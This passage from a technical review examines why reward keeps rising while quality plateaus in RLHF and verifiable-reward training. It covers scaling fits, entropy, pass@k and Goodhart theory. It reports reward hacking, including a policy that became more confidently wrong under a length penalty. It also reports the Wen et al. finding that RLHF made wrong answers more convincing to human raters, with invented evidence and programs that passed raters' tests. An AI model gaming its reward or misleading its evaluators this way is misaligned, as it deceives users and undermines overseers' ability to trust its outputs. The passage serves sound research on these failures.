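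Without the penalty, accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions with free-form answers, stayed at its starting level. With the penalty, responses became shorter as intended, but the policy also expressed more confidence and its TriviaQA accuracy dropped. Multiple-choice accuracy on MMLU did not change.

Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. The length penalty could also have caused the change more directly. At four points per 100 tokens, a 15-token admission of uncertainty lowers the reward by 0.6 points, so training would favour dropping it even if the reward model did not score confident answers higher. In either case, anyone who checked only length would have judged the change a success.

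The team also proved that scores on a fixed set of responses can't distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere, even if those scores include the true reward. The difference shows up only in the new responses that the trained policy writes. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to rule out such a shift. They recommend testing the optimised policy's own responses and tracking length, confidence and flattery together with correctness.

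*CoRe* (2026) describes a related problem in a model that rewrites queries for a video search service. In a pilot, the policy learned to add clauses covering several things the user might have meant, because the relevance model gave higher scores for overlapping words. The system cut each query to a maximum length before scoring it, so the reward did not reflect that the policy was increasingly exceeding the limit. The product team fixed this by penalising length and truncation separately.

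### Approval without correctness

Human ratings are independent of the reward model, but raters can make the same mistakes that the reward model learned from other people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared human approval with known correct answers on two tasks. In one, a policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and raters had three minutes to check the answer against the passage. In the other, raters had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run their own tests.

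| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, reward model trained for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless. The trained policy's wrong arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its wrong programs often passed every test the raters wrote.

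*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) inspected the code for the reading task and found serious problems with the training. The code cut passages of about 5,000 tokens to 482, and GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the passage at all. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

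They then gave the policy and the general reward model the full passages, switched to Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. Reward now rose together with accuracy, which went from 49% to 72%. When they kept Llama 3.1 but shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance, so most of the gain depended on access to the full passages.

A version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They pointed out that truncation is common in training software, and said they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters with no time to read it. But the raters in their study had the passage, so the reward model had less information than the people it was supposed to represent.

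The human ratings remain valid for the policies that Wen and colleagues trained, and they show that approval can rise without correctness, but they are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, so the programming result is still open, although truncation affected about a third of its prompts too. The dispute also suggests that a benchmark may stay flat because the prompts leave out information the policy needs. More of these prompts will not make the policy more accurate, but it can still learn to sound better.

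### Legal answers that never arrive

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, recorded reward and accuracy together during training on yes-or-no legal questions. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and a reward for the number of case citations, the number of legal terms and the length of the response. Correctness played no part in it. They report three early checkpoints out of 476 updates:

| Update | Reward | Accuracy on held-out questions |
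|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 0.500 |
| 30 | −0.342 | 0.440 |
| 45 | −0.088 | 0.333 |

The held-out set had only 84 questions, so these accuracies correspond to 42, 37 and 28 correct answers. The first drop, of five answers, could easily be due to chance, especially since the policy's answers were sampled randomly. The total drop of 14 is about 2.2 standard errors if we treat the checkpoints as independent samples.

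By the end of the run, accuracy on a separate set of 320 questions had clearly fallen, from 0.500 before training to 0.072. However, the policy had mostly stopped giving answers in a form the test could score. The prompt asked for the answer on the last line and responses were limited to 256 tokens, but the reward kept increasing for lengths beyond that limit. By the second half of training, responses averaged 250 tokens, and the share with a readable answer had fallen from 90% to 11%.

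The trained policy was right on 65.7% of the roughly 35 questions it answered, compared with 55.6% before training. This sample is too small to tell whether the policy kept its legal reasoning ability, and on the smaller held-out set it got only one of five right. Sahoo and Shenk used one model and one random seed, and they deliberately designed a poor reward by hand. Their experiment shows how quickly accuracy can fall when the reward ignores it, but doesn't estimate how soon a learned reward model would fail.

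Learned reward models can cause a similar collapse. *RLAR* reports that three policies trained with them scored zero on GSM8K because they put every answer in the format that a different maths benchmark required. Such a score is weak evidence that a policy can no longer do school maths.

### Plateaus and falls

The cases differ in whether the independent measure rose at first, as well as in whether it later fell:

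| Case | Independent measure | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, split data | Second reward model | Fell behind the training reward |
| Bai and colleagues, human ratings | Crowdworkers' choices | Rose less than the reward predicted |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Human preference | Rose, then fell |
| Wen and colleagues | Correct answers | Stayed nearly level |
| Chandna and colleagues, full passages | Correct answers | Rose with the reward |
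| Lamparth and colleagues, no length penalty | TriviaQA accuracy | Stayed level |
| Lamparth and colleagues, length penalty | TriviaQA accuracy | Fell |
| Sahoo and Shenk | Correct answers | Fell, with no early rise |

The flat results differ slightly from the plateau that Hou and colleagues found, because accuracy had not risen first. Wen and colleagues' policy mostly lacked the text it needed, and chat prompts gave Lamparth and colleagues' policy little chance to learn new facts. Bai and colleagues' results are reward gaps, which a longer run might have turned into a fall. Their policies usually stayed below a KL divergence of 100, while Stiennon and colleagues' curve extends to about 250. However, the two projects used different tasks and models, so the same KL divergence need not mean the same amount of exploitation.

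## Training on answers that can be checked

For maths problems and programs, reinforcement learning can reward only responses that match a known solution or pass unit tests, so it doesn't need a learned reward model. If gains also flatten under this kind of verifiable reward, reward model error cannot fully explain the plateaus in RLHF.

The comparison is imperfect because policies can exploit checkers too. Most checkers look only at the final answer, so wrong reasoning that reaches the right answer earns the full reward. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that their models solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On school maths problems from GSM8K, the starting model found at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of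 25. On the harder AIME 2024 competition, the starting model did so for five of six problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. Lucky guesses evidently inflate scores on the hardest problems, but they don't account for most of the correct answers.

Verifiable rewards also make training curves easier to interpret. The training reward is the share of correct answers, so researchers can compare it directly with accuracy on unseen problems.

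### A ceiling that depends on the training method

In ByteDance's comparison of reward types, test scores rose throughout training when unit tests supplied the reward. Gains still shrink in longer experiments. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure how accuracy grows with computing power. They mostly trained an 8B model on Polaris, a set of about 53,000 maths problems, and held back 1,000 for testing. An ordinary update used 48 problems with 16 responses each, so one pass took about 1,100 updates. Longer runs went through the same problems again, so extra computing power added passes over the data but no new prompts.

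Accuracy on the held-out problems rose rapidly during roughly the first pass and then followed a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute used and R₀ the starting accuracy. A is the ceiling, the accuracy the policy would approach with unlimited training. C_mid is the midpoint, the compute at which the policy has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs around it. For the main recipe, the fitted ceiling was 0.610, the midpoint 2,542 GPU-hours and the steepness 1.92. The policy therefore makes 79% of its eventual gain by twice the midpoint, 93% by four times and 98% by eight times.

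The largest run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours and 7,400 updates. A sigmoid with a ceiling of 0.645, fitted to the first half of the run, closely predicted the second half. By that fit, the first 50,000 GPU-hours brought 93% of the possible gain, and the next 50,000 added only about 5%.

Gains can therefore flatten without a learned reward model. This matches only half of the RLHF pattern, because the accuracy that levelled off here was itself the reward, measured on unseen problems, while the reward in Hou and colleagues' runs kept rising.

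Khatri and colleagues came closer to the full pattern when they used small batches. Scores on other maths benchmarks stagnated early while accuracy on the held-out Polaris problems continued to improve. Both measures counted correct answers, so a faulty reward model can't have separated them. The policy was probably learning things that helped with Polaris problems and little else. Larger batches avoided the early stagnation, and they also raised the ceiling:

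| Run | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Main recipe, 768 responses per update | 2,542 | 0.610 |
| 512 responses per update | 2,818 | 0.605 |
| 2,048 responses per update | 10,909 | 0.645 |
| Responses of up to 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 0.645 |
| Larger model (Llama-4 Scout) | 4,242 | 0.710 |

Three repeats of the main recipe suggested a margin of error of about 0.02 for the ceiling. Larger batches and longer responses each raised the ceiling by more than that, but they slowed early progress, so smaller batches and shorter responses would have looked better in a short trial.

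Even rounding errors affected the ceiling. One program generated the responses and another updated the policy, and the two assigned slightly different probabilities to the same token. The update depends on the ratio between these probabilities, so the differences distort it. When Khatri and colleagues computed the final layer at higher numerical precision in both programs, the ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 with the same model, problems and checker. Someone who had seen only the lower curve might well have concluded that the model had nothing more to learn from those problems.

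The size of this effect depends on the rest of the recipe. Removing the precision fix from the final recipe left the 8B model performing about as well but made the larger Scout model worse. Most other changes to the final recipe affected how fast the policy improved more than how well it performed in the end.

Some runs failed because responses ran into the length limit. When 10% to 15% of them did, training usually became unstable, and accuracy fell without recovering. On a graph, this would look much like over-optimisation.

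### More problems or more passes

*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, which first appeared in 2025 and came out in revised form in 2026, covers a wider range of models. Its 63 training runs used Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and more than 50,000 maths problems. The share of held-out problems that a model got wrong, L, followed a power law in the amount of training data, D:

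log L = −k log D + E

E is a constant for each model, and k measures how efficiently the model learns. Suppose k is 0.1 and a model gets 50% of problems wrong after training on 1,000. Each doubling of the data then removes about 7% of the remaining errors. The second thousand problems lower the error rate by 3.3 percentage points, while going from 25,000 to 50,000 lowers it by only 2.4. On a graph with linear axes, the curve would appear to level off even though nothing has gone wrong with the reward or the training.

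Larger models had a higher k, but the advantage shrank beyond 32 billion parameters. The same formula fitted Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. But the training problems came in order of increasing difficulty, so each curve reflects harder problems as well as more of them.

In the experiment on reuse, which kept the total amount of training fixed, results were not clearly worse when the policy saw each problem up to 25 times, but the policy overfitted at 100 times. Khatri and colleagues' largest run probably stayed within the safe range. If each update used 128 problems with 16 responses each, the run went through the training set about 18 times on average. But it dropped problems that the policy already solved at least 90% of the time, so harder problems came up more often than average.

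These results suggest that a developer with an accurate reward could replace most of a large set of maths prompts with repeats of the rest and lose little. An RLHF run that gains nothing from more prompts may therefore not need them, whatever the quality of its reward model.

Choosing which problems to repeat may change only the speed of learning. *Prompt Replay* (Baroian and Berger, 2026) reused problems that the policy solved about half the time, because a mixture of right and wrong responses gives the strongest learning signal. Accuracy rose faster at first than with ordinary training, but then flattened, and the two runs converged. Baroian and Berger attribute this to settings that reused problems too aggressively.

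The gains from maths training were mostly limited to maths. In the Qwen2.5 experiments, accuracy rose on maths benchmarks ranging from easy to hard but barely changed on programming and science questions, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. So a benchmark in another subject can stay flat or fall while an accurate reward rises. The effect outside maths also depends on the starting model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 maths problems, and on many tasks outside maths one model improved while the other declined.

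### Why different formulas fit the same curves

A power law in the error rate implies that the policy could eventually solve every problem, but the sigmoid has a ceiling that is usually lower. They can't both hold indefinitely, but they can look alike over the range that a training run covers. Papers from 2026 often use a third formula, a straight line in the logarithm of computing power, under which every tenfold increase brings the same gain. The table compares this line with an invented sigmoid whose steepness is 1:

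| Computing power | Share of eventual gain, sigmoid | Share of eventual gain, straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Half the midpoint | 33% | 33% |
| Midpoint | 50% | 50% |
| 2 × midpoint | 67% | 67% |
| 4 × midpoint | 80% | 83% |
| 8 × midpoint | 89% | 100% |
| 16 × midpoint | 94% | 117% |

A run that stopped at twice the midpoint could not distinguish the two. In the lower rows, the distance between the sigmoid and its ceiling comes close to halving with each doubling of computing power, which is how a power law behaves. Well past the midpoint, the sigmoid is approximately

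R(C) ≈ A − (A − R₀) · (C_mid / C)^B

and the power law for Qwen2.5 has this form with A equal to 1.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) chose the straight line for this reason. They trained small language models on chess games and then on chess puzzles with a verifiable reward. Most of their runs covered only the early part of the curve, and they point out that nobody can estimate the ceiling reliably without training long enough to approach it.

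In October 2026, Cheng and colleagues tested both formulas by fitting them to the first 200 updates of two Qwen3-14B runs, then extending the runs to 350 updates, which nearly doubled the computing power used. The two fits were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 updates. After that, the run on maths alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on maths and programming levelled off and followed the sigmoid better. Predictions were less reliable for programming and planning benchmarks than for maths. Cheng and colleagues also proved, for a simplified model of training, that both formulas closely approximate the true curve over a limited range, so a good fit over such a range is poor evidence for or against a ceiling.

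The choice of formula can hide an approaching plateau. Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law with an adjustable ceiling to the first half of their largest run and got an accuracy ceiling of 1.0. When they left out more of the early training, the estimate fell to 0.74. Accuracy levelled off near 0.65, which a sigmoid fitted to the same data predicted in both cases.

### Training on a single problem

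In RLHF, the reward can keep rising after benchmark scores have stopped improving. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, found the reverse with a verifiable reward. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on copies of one maths problem. Accuracy on that problem approached 100% within 100 steps, but test scores continued to rise. In a run on one problem, the average over six maths benchmarks rose 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. In a run on a different problem, it rose 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000.

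Training on one problem matched training on 1,209:

| Training problems | MATH500 | Average of six maths benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| 1 | 73.6% | 35.7% |
| 2 | 74.8% | 36.6% |
| 1,209 | 73.6% | 35.9% |

A policy can keep learning from a problem it nearly always solves because it still makes occasional mistakes. Each step used eight responses to each of 128 copies of the problem, so at 99% accuracy about ten of the 1,024 responses are wrong. When one response in a group of eight is wrong, GRPO gives it an advantage of −2.6 and each correct response +0.4, so even a rare mistake has a large effect on the update. Wang and colleagues found that this reward-driven part of the training produced most of the improvement, and that encouraging varied responses increased the improvement.

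With 1,209 training problems, accuracy on those problems was still rising after 2,000 steps, but test scores had stopped improving significantly by about step 1,000. By then the policy had seen each problem about 106 times, close to the number of repeats that caused overfitting in the Qwen2.5 experiments. But the number of repeats can't be the whole cause, since the runs on one problem repeated it 128 times in every step and showed no overfitting until after step 1,400. Even then, responses to the training problem degenerated into multilingual gibberish that still contained the correct solution, while responses to test problems remained readable and accurate.

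The policy may have learned little mathematics from one problem. The starting model could already do nearly all of the first problem, which ended in calculating the cube root of 2,048. The answer is about 12.7, which the model gave in 57.8% of its attempts. The answer key had 12.8, so the checker rejected the more accurate answer, yet training on the problem still worked.

Much of the gain seems to have come from bringing out ability the model already had. When Wang and colleagues trained the same model without rewarding correct answers, only encouraging it to vary its choice of tokens, its MATH500 score rose by 27.4 points, compared with 37.6 points from training on one problem. They also found that learning to format answers correctly explained a large part of the improvement, both with some single problems and with the full set.

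The result may also depend on the model. Baroian and Berger warn that Qwen2.5-Math can improve even with spurious rewards, and that their results with it did not carry over to other models. Wang and colleagues did see substantial gains with other models, including Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, so the result doesn't depend entirely on Qwen2.5-Math. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single well-chosen maths problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology.

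If early gains come mostly from the model learning to use abilities it already has, they would be quick and need few prompts. Progress would then slow because learning something new is harder. This could produce a plateau with either kind of reward.

### Responses that become too alike

The ByteDance team suspected that its policies learned less as their responses became more alike. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Cui, Zhang and colleagues, proposes that this loss of diversity limits performance. They trained 11 open models from four families and tracked the entropy of their next-token probabilities. According to a blog summary with the same title (2025), entropy fell by 73% and the policies made 76% of their eventual gain in the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training.

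Accuracy R and entropy H followed

R = −a · e^H + b

where a and b are constants for each model and set of problems. As entropy approaches zero, accuracy approaches b − a, which acts as a ceiling. If entropy starts at 0.3, for example, the formula implies that a policy has made 76% of its possible gain when 73% of its entropy is gone, the same proportions as in the experiments.

Entropy falls because training usually makes already probable tokens more probable. When a likely token has a high advantage, the update concentrates the distribution further. Rewarding an unlikely token spreads the distribution out, but this happens less often.

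Accuracy and entropy both change as training proceeds, so a formula linking them doesn't show that one causes the other. Cui and colleagues therefore limited the updates on the tokens that contribute most to the fall in entropy. verl's *Recipe* (2025), their summary in a training library's documentation, reports that the better of their two methods raised the average score on seven maths benchmarks from 38.6 to 40.6 for a 7B model and from 45.8 to 52.2 for a 32B model. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) reports that with ordinary GRPO, entropy was largely gone by about step 175 and the test score levelled off around then, while a run with controlled entropy kept improving.

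These experiments are good evidence that lost diversity can cause a plateau, but entropy doesn't reliably show when it does. Khatri and colleagues compared runs with 768 and 2,048 responses per update. Entropy followed almost the same path in both, yet the run with larger batches did much better on downstream benchmarks. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites work in which deliberately reducing entropy improved results. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, describes runs in which low entropy accompanied useful learning, and one in which entropy stayed high while accuracy only fluctuated.

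Token entropy measures variety in wording as well as in method, so it can be high even when a policy always solves a problem the same way. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) gives a constructed example in which the entropy of a policy's strategies falls from 2.77 to 2.14 while its token entropy rises from 6.85 to 7.27. Cheng and colleagues measured strategies more directly by grouping 16 responses to each of 240 questions by method. Maths training reduced the average number of methods per question from 3.24 to 2.66.

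Lost diversity also doesn't easily explain why the reward keeps rising, unless the policy is learning from a reward model's small errors in scoring nearly identical responses.

### Limits set by the starting model

Reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the policy produces. If the policy never solves a problem, every response earns zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem. Yue and colleagues argue that current training mainly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

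Their evidence comes from pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while a large k shows which problems the model can solve at all. In one of their runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but pass@256 fell steadily. Across maths, programming and visual problems, trained models beat their starting models when given few attempts but fell behind them when given many. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, a 32B starting model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.

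Accuracy and coverage can move in opposite directions. A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training lowers its success rate on that problem to 0.1%, the chance drops to 23%. Pass@1 on the problem falls by less than two percentage points, which a small improvement on other problems easily outweighs.

Lost diversity accounts for only part of the decline. Yue and colleagues made the trained model's sampling more random until its entropy matched the starting model's, and it still solved fewer problems than the starting model. Training on a stronger model's responses raised the whole curve. This suggests that learning new methods of reasoning can help when more reinforcement learning does not.

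The policies still hadn't exhausted what their starting models could do. With all six algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared, the trained policy's pass@1 remained more than 40 points below the starting model's pass@256. But training may be unable to close much of that gap in practice. If a model solves a problem once in 256 attempts, a group of eight responses has only a 3% chance of containing a correct one, so the policy would rarely get anything to learn from.

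Later experiments show that reinforcement learning can also widen coverage. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model on maths, and its pass@1 on BoxNet, a planning task it had rarely solved before, rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. On AIME 2024, the same model's accuracy improved but its coverage shrank. Adding programming problems to the training reversed the direction of the change on a programming benchmark. Cheng and colleagues also showed mathematically that shifting probability between existing strategies can widen or shrink coverage, so wider coverage doesn't prove that the policy learned a new strategy. Of the trained model's responses, 12.7% used a method that appeared in none of the starting model's 16 responses to the same question, but a larger sample from the starting model might have contained some of those methods.

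The chess experiments make this easier to examine because each position has a limited number of moves. On easy puzzles, Shen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mainly made the model more likely to choose correct moves it already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised the probability of correct moves the model had almost never chosen, but it also made some wrong moves more likely. With the same amount of reinforcement learning, models with more pretraining improved faster and reached higher accuracy. A 1B language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. The starting model affects how quickly gains shrink, even if it doesn't set a strict limit.

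### The scale of training by late 2026

Developers have greatly increased this kind of training despite its diminishing returns. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of the computing power used for its pretraining. OpenAI used more than ten times as much computing power for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1, and xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. The chess experiments suggest one reason to continue, because the best share of computing power to use for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total for a 20-million-parameter model grew.

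Cheng and colleagues cite Meta's account of Muse Spark, a model announced in April 2026. Its training scores rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each equal gain required multiplying the total number of steps by the same factor. This shows that large-scale training can still bring steady gains, but it doesn't show how much the model improved on other tasks or how close it was to a ceiling.

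## Theories of why reward and quality separate

A theory of the plateau has to explain both why the policy stops improving on benchmarks and why its reward keeps rising. Several well-known arguments explain only one of these, because they imply either that quality lags behind reward but never levels off, or that both level off together.

### The square root of KL divergence

In Gao and colleagues' simulations, reward eventually grew roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence. Anthropic's 2022 training runs showed a similar pattern. A short calculation explains why this should happen when the policy has changed only a little.

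Suppose training changes the probability of each response y to

π(y) = π₀(y) · (1 + ε · h(y))

where h describes which responses become more or less likely and ε is the size of the change. Probabilities must still add up to one, so h averages zero over the starting policy's responses. The average reward then changes by

ε · Cov(h, r)

which is proportional to ε. For the KL divergence, we need the average of log(1 + εh) over the new policy's responses. For small ε, this logarithm is about εh − ε²h²/2. The term in ε drops out because h averages zero, which leaves

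KL ≈ ½ · ε² · Var(h)

Doubling the change to the policy therefore doubles the gain in reward but quadruples the KL divergence, so the gain is proportional to d. It is largest when h is proportional to the reward itself:

reward gain ≈ √2 · σᵣ · d

where σᵣ is the standard deviation of the reward among the starting policy's responses. If σᵣ is 1, a KL divergence of 0.01 gives a gain of 0.14 points, and 0.04 gives 0.28. The argument assumes that the starting policy is not already at a maximum of the reward, which is safe for a model that has only had supervised fine-tuning.

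The same steps work for true quality, q, when the policy moves in the direction that increases reward fastest:

quality gain ≈ √2 · d · Cov(q, r) / σᵣ

Both gains are straight lines in d, and quality rises by a fixed fraction of the rise in reward, so the theory predicts a gap from the start but no plateau. Both lines become square-root curves when plotted against KL divergence, which makes them look as if they are levelling off. They stay straight when plotted against training steps, because KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps in Gao and colleagues' runs. If quality flattens when plotted against prompts or steps, the flattening must have another cause.

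Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, worked out the next term:

quality gain ≈ A · d + B · d²

A is the slope given above. B depends mainly on whether responses with unusually high or low rewards are better or worse than average, with a correction for skewed reward distributions. B is zero if expected quality rises linearly with reward and the reward distribution is symmetric. If A is positive and B is negative, the gain starts to flatten. The curve then has the same form as the parabola that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-N sampling, so their β may partly reflect this early flattening.

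Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated, then predicted the gain on other items from the same collections. Including B made the predictions more accurate. However, they tested only KL divergences up to 0.10, and even picking the best of four responses gives a divergence of 0.64. When they trained a model with DPO, the gain was about half what their idealised calculation gave at the same KL divergence. A negative B is therefore a sign that the gain starts to flatten early, but it doesn't establish that quality will later stop rising or start to fall.

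### Random error and the constant gap

Goodhart's law covers several different mechanisms. Gao and colleagues used a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant to interpret their results:

| Form | How reward and quality separate | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The reward contains random error, so high scores are partly luck | Gap |
| Causal | The reward depends on a feature that accompanies quality without producing it | Gap |
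| Extremal | A relationship that held in the preference data breaks down for unusual responses | Plateau or fall |
| Adversarial | The policy actively manipulates the reward model | Hard to predict |

Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to produce the adversarial form, and warned that their fitted laws might fail once models can.

Regressional error is the easiest to calculate. Let the reward be X + Z, where X is true quality and Z is independent error, both normally distributed. For each point that the reward rises, expected quality rises by

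Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If quality and the error have equal variance, each one-point gain in reward brings half a point of quality, so a reward gain of 20 brings a quality gain of 10. If the error has three times the variance of quality, each point of reward brings only a quarter of a point. A noisier reward model makes the line less steep but keeps it straight, so under this theory the gap widens indefinitely and quality never plateaus. Gao and colleagues' gold scores eventually fell, so random error of this kind can't have been the only problem.

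In reality, a reward model's errors probably depend on quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, allowed for this by giving quality and error a covariance c. The fraction becomes

(Var(X) + c) / (Var(X) + Var(Z) + 2c)

If quality has a variance of 2 and error has a variance of 1, the fraction is 67% when c is zero, 63% when c is 0.5 and 75% when c is −0.5. If the error varies more than quality does and c is sufficiently negative, the fraction can be zero or negative, in which case quality stays flat or falls from the start. No choice of numbers makes quality rise first and level off later, because when two quantities are jointly normal, the expected value of one changes linearly with the other.

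Majka and El-Mhamdi also proved that the correlation between reward and quality shrinks towards zero among the highest-scoring responses, even while average quality keeps rising. This may partly explain why Anthropic's reward model ranked pairs from its later policies less accurately. A drop in accuracy among good responses is therefore weak evidence that further training has stopped helping.

### Responses unlike the preference data

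Gao and colleagues attributed the fall in their gold scores mainly to extremal error. As training changes the policy, its responses become less like those in the preference data, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. They interpreted β in their formula as a measure of this effect, which would explain why β shrank as the reward model grew. Regressional error would instead appear in α, as a lower slope from the start.

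A hypothetical example shows how this can make the reward keep rising while more policy training data adds little. Suppose a reward model was trained on answers of 50 to 300 words, in which every extra 100 words added a point of quality, and it applies the same rule to longer answers. As the policy's answers grow from 100 to 300 words, reward and quality both rise by two points. As they grow from 300 to 500 words, the reward rises by another two points, but quality stays level if the extra words only repeat the answer, and falls if they make the answer harder to find. Training the policy on new prompts would not help, because the reward model would overrate long answers to those too, but training the reward model on comparisons that include long answers would help.

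Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, found some direct evidence for this account. They trained several reward models on the same prompts but varied how many of the comparisons used the policy's own responses:

| Comparisons using the policy's own responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on responses from the standard dataset |
|---|---|---|
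| None | 59% | 76% |
| Half | 64% | 76% |
| All | 66% | 63% |

Reward models that were accurate on the dataset but inaccurate on the policy's own responses improved the policy little and tended to cause reward hacking. Accuracy on the policy's responses was measured before training, so it doesn't show how quickly the reward models became less accurate as the policy changed.

Errors can also do damage without any drift into unfamiliar territory. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* gives an example with three possible responses to one prompt, which *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses to show how optimisation can select a rare mistake:

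| Response | Starting probability | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward correctly ranks A above B but slightly overrates C. With a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β). Applying this formula to the example with weaker and weaker penalties gives:

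| β | KL divergence | Probability of C | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.033 | 0.61 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 2.30 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |

Quality rises while A replaces B and falls once C replaces A. The reward model's mistake was there from the start but had little effect while C was rare. But the reward curve doesn't quite match the one in large training runs, because over four fifths of the reward gain comes before quality starts to fall.

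We can't tell from KL divergence alone how much damage a reward model's errors will do. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a policy can move far in a direction where the scores stay accurate, or move slightly and land on an exploit. Some errors are harmless however far the policy moves. For example, a reward model that overrates every response by the same amount still ranks them perfectly, so optimising its score can't lower quality. Wahi cites an analysis of best-of-N and related methods that found four possible patterns in quality as optimisation increases: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, an immediate fall, and a fall followed by a recovery. We can't predict much about which will occur if we know only that the reward model is imperfect.

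### Rare but enormous errors

The damage also depends on how large the rarest errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the reward is heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence close to zero.

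If one response in 10,000 has a mistaken reward of 100, a policy that writes it once in 100 responses gains about one point of average reward at a KL divergence of 0.04. If one response in a million has a reward of 1,000, writing it once in 1,000 responses gives the same gain at a KL divergence of 0.006. If rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a score of 100 would be so improbable that writing such a response once in 100 would take a KL divergence of about 50.

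In these heavy-tailed examples, almost all of the policy's responses stay the same, so average quality barely changes while the reward rises. Kwa and colleagues also studied a simpler form of optimisation, which keeps only responses whose reward exceeds a threshold. In this model, if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, average quality rises at moderate thresholds, then falls back to its starting level but not below it. The initial rise occurs because a good response can pass with a smaller positive error. With independent, light-tailed errors and no upper limit on quality, weakening the KL penalty lets quality grow indefinitely.

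Outcomes can be worse when error and quality are dependent. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's models, large errors occur mainly on poor responses, and quality falls towards its minimum as the threshold rises. It falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, so tail thickness alone doesn't determine how bad the outcome is.

Heavy tails are probably not the usual cause of the plateau. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models on 16,000 responses from a chat model and found rewards that looked roughly normally distributed, although one of the models gave less clear results on random text. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards, and using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 points at a KL divergence of 13. Their theorem shows only that policies that exploit heavy tails exist, and ordinary training may never find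 them. However, the reward models were small by today's standards, and a light-tailed reward suggests light-tailed error without proving it.

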